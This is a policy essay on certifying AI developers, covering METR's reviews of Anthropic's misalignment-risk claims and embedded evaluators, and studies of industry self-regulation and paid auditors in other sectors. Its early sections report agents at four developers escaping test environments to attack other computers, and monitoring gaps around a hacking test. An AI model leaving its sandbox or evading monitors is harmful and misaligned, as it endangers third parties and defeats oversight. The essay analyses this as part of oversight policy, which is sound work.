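Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its safety claims in unusual depth. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks for a March 2026 review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

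METR's most informative review, in October 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR again saw material that the public did not, including examples Anthropic had withheld from the published version. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk.

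But METR reached this conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

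A certificate with only a pass or a fail would have left out most of this. Both organizations rated the risk as low, so METR could have issued a pass. But safety that depends on a model's limited capability may disappear with the next model, and is less likely to last than safety that comes from good monitoring. A buyer or regulator who knew METR's reasons would want a new assessment soon and pay attention to how capable the next model was.

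One review can't establish how Anthropic compares with other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) helps with that comparison by describing a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four are Forum members, and they have accepted outside scrutiny of a kind that the Forum has never published.

### Evaluators inside the companies

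In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
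| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Evaluators with this kind of access could have caught several of the problems at OpenAI. They might have asked why the monitors did not cover a hacking test, or met the employees whose emails led to no action. They can also study models that a company never releases.

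Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work on site. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank examiner represents a public authority and the bank cannot ask for a different one. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. If the arrangement went badly, Anthropic could presumably let it lapse, though doing so in public would be embarrassing.

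Redactions are less worrying if readers know whether they matter. METR stated in its pilot assessment that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Every embedded evaluator could publish a similar statement. Delays may be harder to handle. Two weeks could give OpenAI time to fix a security flaw, but a delay until after a release would make the finding useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

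Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them openly. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. According to Korbak, the Associated Press reported that month, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that caution by stating in writing what employees may share.

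### Silence looks like safety

A company's public incident record depends on how many incidents happen, how many the company notices and how many it publishes. Suppose one developer's agents cause 20 serious incidents in a year, and the developer notices 15 and publishes them all. A second developer's agents cause 60, but that developer notices only 12 and publishes two. The first developer would appear more than seven times as dangerous, although its agents caused a third as many incidents.

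杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their agents left test environments and attacked other computers. With OpenAI, that makes four Forum members that have disclosed such cases. Members may run the most dangerous experiments, since they build some of the most capable models, but they may also just monitor more closely or admit more than other companies do. A low count from a developer that publishes little is therefore weak evidence of safety.

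Scorecards have the opposite bias, because they reward disclosure. OpenAI came first in the White House study and also had the most published incidents of this kind, and openness may have contributed to both. A certifier that marked companies down for every incident they reported would discourage them from looking for incidents. It would do better to penalize incidents that a company hid or should have noticed, and to credit prompt reporting.

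Laws can also leave gaps. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role, would require developers to report certain serious events only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion the bill cites as an example began during a structured test, so a developer might argue that it didn't have to report a similar one.

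Incidents that victims discover are less subject to this kind of selection, because the developer cannot conceal them. They can also be used as a rough check on the developer's own list of incidents. If victims and researchers found ten break-ins by a company's agents, and the company had already reported eight of them, its list would probably be about 80% complete. If it had reported only one, a short list would suggest underreporting. The estimate would be too high if the break-ins that victims notice are also the easiest for the developer to spot. Still, an association could collect the necessary reports without access to anyone's models.

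## Studies of industry-run certification in other sectors

Most AI certifiers are too new to judge by results. SAFA has not launched, and the Frontier Model Forum is three years old. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries", and some of those industries have much longer records. Researchers have examined whether members of industry schemes did better than other firms, using counts of toxic releases and serious accidents at chemical plants, and automated tests of hundreds of thousands of websites.

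### Who joins and what changes

A simple comparison of members and non-members has the same weakness here as it did for the Forum, because it doesn't separate the scheme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joins. The error can also run in the opposite direction, since companies with bad records might join to learn from better ones. Members would then look worse than outsiders even if the scheme helped them.

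Researchers have several ways to isolate the effect:

- Fixed effects: they compare each firm with itself before and after it joins. This removes lasting differences between firms, but only firms that join or leave provide information.
- Matching: they pair each member with a non-member of similar size, location and so on. Differences that nobody measured can still mislead them.
- Difference-in-differences: they compare how members and non-members changed after a new rule took effect for members only.
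- Instrumental variables: they look for something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other influence on the outcome.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain the last method with a hypothetical case. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining an industry scheme to reduce pollution then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. But membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If pollution in Louisiana changes when Dow joins, the scheme is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow would have made the same improvements in Louisiana without the scheme.

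These methods help a legislator who wants to know whether a scheme improves conduct. Someone deciding whether to trust a certificate also needs the simple comparison between members and non-members, because a chemical plant is just as dangerous to its neighbors whether the scheme made it so or dangerous firms tend to join.

### Responsible Care and pollution

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

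The program had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

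King and Lenox (2000) used US government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated whether each plant released more than expected for its size and type of product.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. This difference in improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, partly because few firms joined or left. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

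Total emissions across the industry also fell faster after the program began, mostly because of non-members, whose yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

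*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using instrumental variables to account for owners choosing whether to join the program. Plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution because an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that the program reduced pollution at the average member plant.

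A voluntary safety program could make pollution worse by protecting its members from pressure. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders have more trouble identifying a careless company when it adopts the same code as a careful one. After an accident, the careless company can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed normal practice.

Responsible Care seems to have protected chemical companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, then less once the industry had set up the program. This is a reason to doubt that fear of a shared scandal will keep AI companies strict. If an association calms the public, its members have less to fear from the next scandal, whether or not they have become safer.

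Self-regulation is easier when an industry's members suffer from the problem. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Andrew King, Tuck School of Business) describes Australian lobster fishermen who agreed to catch less and earned more, because the lobsters they left behind produced more eggs. Chemical companies, by contrast, bear little of the harm from their own pollution. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a stolen model or a hijacked agent hurts them directly, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people.

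### The same program and accidents

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. The estimate using matching was only 0.66.

According to a presentation of the results, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, these estimates are based on only 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

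The larger estimate also conflicts with a separate estimate that covers only accidents involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the program's codes. The larger estimate implies that members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year without the program. The separate estimate implies about 6.7, though it counts only some of those accidents, so at least one of these figures must be well off. The matching estimate is more believable. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, so preventing another 0.66 would be a reduction of about 30%.

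Non-members' plants had only 1.12 accidents per 100. Membership could therefore indicate a higher accident risk at a plant even if the program made that plant safer. The same could be true of an AI association if its members built the most dangerous models but handled them better than they would have without it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that Responsible Care could reduce accidents but not pollution because the two goals cost companies different amounts. Preventing accidents saves money on insurance and lawsuits, and much of it depends on managers' attention. The program encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and discuss their records with one another at regional meetings. Workers also want a safe plant. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and a company may gain nothing from it, especially if no law limits the chemical.

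This explanation fits the evidence, though neither study tested it directly. If it also applies to AI, associations will help most with measures that companies already have reason to take, such as protecting model weights from theft and warning one another about jailbreaks, and least with costly measures that mainly benefit outsiders, such as delaying a release to finish testing. The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing is an example of the first kind.

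### What outside auditors added

The chemical association first tried a milder kind of checking, in which people from other companies in the industry could review a member's management systems from 1996. In 1998, a campaign group tested the program by asking plants for information that the program required them to share, and only 25% were willing and able to provide it (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

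In 2005, the association made certification by independent auditors compulsory. Every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. This gave researchers a chance to compare members and non-members before and after the change, and two studies looked for improvements:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect.
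- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

Before these studies came out, King had been more hopeful about the reforms and had reported early signs that they were working. The studies don't rule out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But they give reason to doubt that independent auditors alone will fix a weak scheme.

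The most likely reason is that certification didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company only had to show auditors that it had a management system and was making progress, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. An honest auditor could therefore certify a heavily polluting plant. AI management certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 have the same limitation, as does the European quality-management standard EN 18286.

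Management certificates may work better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Companies chose to get that certificate, whereas Responsible Care required its own of every member, including those that saw it only as paperwork. Responsible Care's auditors also had less to add over time, because government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

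The program's effect on accidents may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a method like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Other companies may have caught up by then, or the early benefit may have been smaller than it appeared.

### TRUSTe and the certified websites

TRUSTe certified websites for privacy and let them display its seal. Its income came from the sites it certified. In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

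In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and looked for spyware. One TRUSTe-certified site that offered "free" gifts generated 485 emails a week to a single address.

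The sample contained more than 500,000 popular sites. In a blog post about the results, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reported that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, more than twice the rate for uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

Almost 95% of the sites TRUSTe certified were trustworthy, but it certified a larger share of untrustworthy sites than of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have become slightly more suspicious of a site on seeing the seal.

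Sites certified by TRUSTe could be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, even if TRUSTe made no site worse, if sites with something to hide were keener to get a seal. TRUSTe's requirements did little to keep those sites out. Edelman found that some of the requirements repeated what the law or credit-card companies already demanded. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices.

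TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, that every successful site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The 12% failure rate is weak evidence of careful screening, because a certifier can reject that many applicants and still pass most of the bad ones.

The objection to SiteAdvisor is stronger. Edelman sat on its advisory board. A site could also follow its published privacy policy fully and still send hundreds of emails a week, so Edelman's results don't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. But few visitors would have understood a seal with "trust" in its name to mean only that a site kept to its privacy policy. A company that advertises an AI management certificate as proof of a safe model would exploit the same confusion.

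The FTC (2015) later cast doubt on TRUSTe's claim that its process was rigorous, alleging that between 2006 and 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. Skipped rechecks would matter even more for AI, where test results go out of date quickly.

A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter entry requirements, and Edelman found that it provided a limited but positive signal. BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, so such fees don't always make a seal worthless. The stricter requirements plausibly explain the better result, though BBBOnline may also have attracted different applicants.

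### Nuclear power and the regulator in the closet

Supporters of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's 1994 book on nuclear safety after the Three Mile Island accident, in which he credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of further accidents.

King and Lenox point to several differences between the nuclear power and chemical industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had fewer members, and government regulation reduced competition among them. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backed INPO. Rees calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

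After two disclosures, INPO's members had good reason to fix problems before a third, because a power company could not carry on as before with a closed reactor. TRUSTe also revoked only two certificates in its first decade, but a website could keep operating without its seal.

INPO's example also suggests that an industry body can keep most of what it learns confidential and still tell a regulator when a member refuses to fix a serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members share embarrassing information because they trust it to stay private, might adopt a similar rule. Its members might then confide less, so the rule would work best if they could not avoid scrutiny by leaving.

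Researchers would find it hard to prove that INPO itself made reactors safer. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms usually join a program at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Any improvement might also have come from the commission or from lessons the companies learned after Three Mile Island. The case for INPO therefore relies on a detailed history of one industry, which is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of chemical plants. If every leading AI developer joined SAFA at its launch, researchers would also lack a comparison group.

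Insurance is another way to give companies a stake in one another's conduct. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that a specialized insurer cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so each developer would lose money if another caused a disaster. The developers would all have reason to demand inspections and charge careless members more.

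Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking. The proposal would therefore need a government mandate. Trout's employer insures AI and has an obvious interest in the idea, though Trout says it did not fund the research.

### Brokers and the unused label

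FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has faced complaints that it is too lenient, even though the government supervises it. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. According to Kahn, it did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved it, based on customer complaints, regulatory cases and ties to brokers from firms that had lost their membership.

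SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it is not a neutral judge of FINRA. One year is also a short trial, and some firms might have gotten rid of their worst brokers to avoid the label. Still, investors could not tell a firm that FINRA had cleared from one it had not yet labeled. A missing CAICT certificate creates a similar doubt about a Chinese AI model.

Kahn also reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules properly. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. These allegations come from people who know the system, but they don't measure how often FINRA lets misconduct pass. Bennett's point about fines also applies to California's SB 53, since its maximum penalty of $1 million is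 small for the largest AI developers.

### Which features went with better results

The table compares the schemes on four features that might make a certifier stricter. The fifth column covers informal kinds of shared liability as well as insurance.

| Scheme | Sanctions | Outside checks | Regulator behind it | Do members pay for one another's failures? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Expulsion possible, apparently never used | None required | Regulators oversaw the plants, not the program | Yes, through reputation | More pollution; probably fewer accidents in the early years |
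| Responsible Care, from 2005 | System for disciplining members | Auditors check management systems | As before | Yes, through reputation | No detectable benefit from the auditors |
| TRUSTe | Two revocations in ten years | Mostly complaints and sites' own statements | FTC could punish deception | Unclear | Certified sites more often untrustworthy |
| INPO | Disclosure to the regulator | The regulator could inspect | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes, at least through reputation | Probably safer reactors, but hard to prove |
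| FINRA | Fines and warning labels | FINRA inspects firms | SEC | Unclear | Disputed; the label went unused in its first year |

There are too few schemes to work out how much each feature contributed. Outside checks did little for Responsible Care when they covered only management systems. FINRA has strong powers and a supervisor but still faces credible complaints. INPO, the most promising case, combined a serious sanction with a regulator willing to act.

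The Frontier Model Forum has no published sanctions and no outside checks on its members, so it looks most like the early Responsible Care. Responsible Care required more on paper, because its members had to assess themselves every year against a long list of practices. The Forum's members share a reputation, as chemical companies did, so this does not set the Forum apart.

SAFA would add outside auditors, as the chemical association did in 2005. It could improve on that reform by having the auditors test models and safeguards rather than review paperwork. SAFA has no plans for a supervisor and has announced no penalties for developers. Its founders could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance that auditors will report serious, unfixed problems to a public authority. California would be an obvious recipient because it can already penalize a large developer that breaks its own safety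 framework.

Ministry backing makes AIIA's structure closer to INPO's than either American body's is. AIIA also has CAICT's tests, though CAICT is not really an outside body. AIIA's pledges have no binding enforcement, and neither AIIA nor CAICT appears to have announced a case in which a bad test result led the ministry to stop a release. None of the three bodies has a reported arrangement that would make members pay for one another's accidents.

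## Experiments on paid auditors and on people who see a seal

The schemes for chemical plants and websites differed in many ways, so their results can't show how much it matters who pays the certifier. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence, because the pollution regulator let economists change how some auditors got their work and pay.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of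 plant in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things during 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
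- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some control plants, which showed how honestly auditors reported under the old system. Suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. An auditor who makes up a number has good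 reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

The table covers all the pollutants and treats the repeat measurements as the truth.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | About 65% | About 14% |
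| Chance that a passed reading was really a violation | About 34% | About 8% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true figures are somewhat higher.

Gujarat's ordinary auditors were therefore somewhat better than the lenient certifier in the earlier example, which passed 90% of unsafe models. The reforms made them slightly better than the strict certifier, which passed 20%.

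The reforms worked by changing how firms reported, rather than by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

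### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

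The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. These plants probably cut the most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under 1.5 times the limit.

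If SAFA had honest auditors but could not act on their findings, outsiders might get better information while developers behaved much as before.

### Four reforms in one package

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The flat fee was also nearly twice what control plants paid, so the change in how auditors were paid also raised their pay.

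Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus started for the whole reformed group at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. There was also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after someone had rechecked one of their readings.

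Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and checks do little if auditors can still win contracts by being known for leniency. This is plausible, but the Gujarat trial did not test it. Its results therefore would not prove that an AI scheme that introduced only a flat fee would work.

The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and software now chooses the auditor. The regulator also acted on the recommendation to set fees in advance, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that helped pay for the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check auditors' work. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that checkers might eventually start colluding with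 auditors.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. But *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realize how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody's pay depended on their answers. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably made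 the auditors more careful than usual.

The second experiment used members of the public. Pairs of buyers and sellers negotiated the sale of a company, and each buyer and seller had an agent to advise them. The agents also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

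Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and how they were paid made no significant difference to the private estimates. In the third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee and were again biased. Those who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each of these two experiments had only 56 agents, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or personal contact. Unlike real auditors, the participants also faced no punishment for fraud.

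These results suggest that a flat fee may not be enough if the auditor still thinks of the developer as the client. The Gujarat reforms changed how auditors were paid and also stopped plants from hiring their own. Many judgments in AI audits, such as whether a developer has tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, are more like the accounting cases than a pollution reading. An auditor working for an insurer or a public authority might judge them differently from one working for the developer, even at the same fee.

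### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people don't discount advice enough after they learn that the adviser has a conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate answers, while the advisers' pay varied.

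| Advisers earned more when the estimate was | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | $16.48 |
| High | No | $20.16 |
| High | Yes | $24.16 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed a jar was worth. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the gap was more than twice as large. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect estimators to apply, or they may feel less guilty about giving biased advice after a warning.

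Other researchers later found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation or when their audience could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to recognize. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the argument fits AI well, because if an auditor concludes that a model's safeguards are adequate, outsiders will rarely be able to prove that the auditor didn't believe it.

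Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That depends on the clients wanting the truth, as the estimators in such experiments do. AI auditors compete for business from developers, some of whom would prefer a lenient verdict, so competition could make the problem worse, as it apparently did in Gujarat.

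Associations should still disclose who funds them, because readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about. But the Frontier Model Forum's openness about its members' fees doesn't make its judgments more independent. The experiment in which students guessed the value of coins may not predict how a bank's procurement team would treat an auditor's report, since the team has more time and more at stake.

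### Do people discount a seal for who issues it?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. A label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the AI performed were harder to address. This is a problem for safety certificates, because people may rely on them most where a mistake would do the most harm.

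People who work with AI have doubts about certification but often rely on it anyway. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. Ten complained of having to put "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. Two said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off. Both worked in IT infrastructure or security at very large companies, and both were among the ten, so they felt they had to take the result on trust even though they knew why an auditor might be lenient.

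The researchers found these professionals through their own contacts, so the numbers don't measure how common such views are. The interviews suggest that a buyer might not act on its doubts because it may have no better certificate to ask for and no way to test the product itself. Three of the 15 thought ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical assessments of AI systems, and two wanted certificates with quantifiable validation.

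An unpublished experiment that Cain describes suggests that warnings about a source may have little effect. Students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, while others learned that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

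A seal is different from a number, so this is only indirect evidence that people would discount an industry-funded certificate too little. Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by showing people the same label on the same product and attributing it to the developers' association, a government institute or an independent laboratory. They could then add a sentence about who paid for it. If trust barely changed, a weak industry certificate would influence the public almost as much as a strict independent one. Internet users had a similar problem with TRUSTe, because they couldn't tell from its seal that certified sites were less trustworthy on average than uncertified ones.

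### Could the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI auditors have rough counterparts in Gujarat.

| Gujarat reform | Closest proposal for AI | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | Few auditors to choose from |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers | A few developers would supply most of the pool |
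| Repeat measurements | Independent checks on the quality of audits, and an "auditor of auditors" | Few people are qualified to check |
| Bonus for accuracy | Loss of accreditation for poor work | No agreed right answer |

The "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit body modeled on the one that oversees US financial auditors. The government would have the final say over its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. SAFA would do part of this job, but the government would not have the final say over its standards.

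Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. The coin-jar results are a reason to treat disclosure as a supplement to the other safeguards. The standard terms of engagement they propose probably matter more, but would be weaker than random assignment if the developer could still choose the auditor.

Since SAFA plans to decide which auditors are qualified, it could also choose one for each developer and collect the fees. But about 30% of Gujarat's plants filed no report in a given year, even though the law required them to have an audit. Developers could avoid an audit more easily, since SAFA would be voluntary.

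#### A handful of developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one check a year for the whole industry, far too few to tell which auditors were accurate. But with so few audits, checkers could repeat part of every one.

Random assignment would also give less protection. With only four qualified auditors, each would have a one-in-four chance of being assigned a given developer every year. A developer couldn't pick the most lenient auditor, but it could reward that auditor with other work, such as help with internal testing. The rules would therefore have to cover side contracts as well as audit fees.

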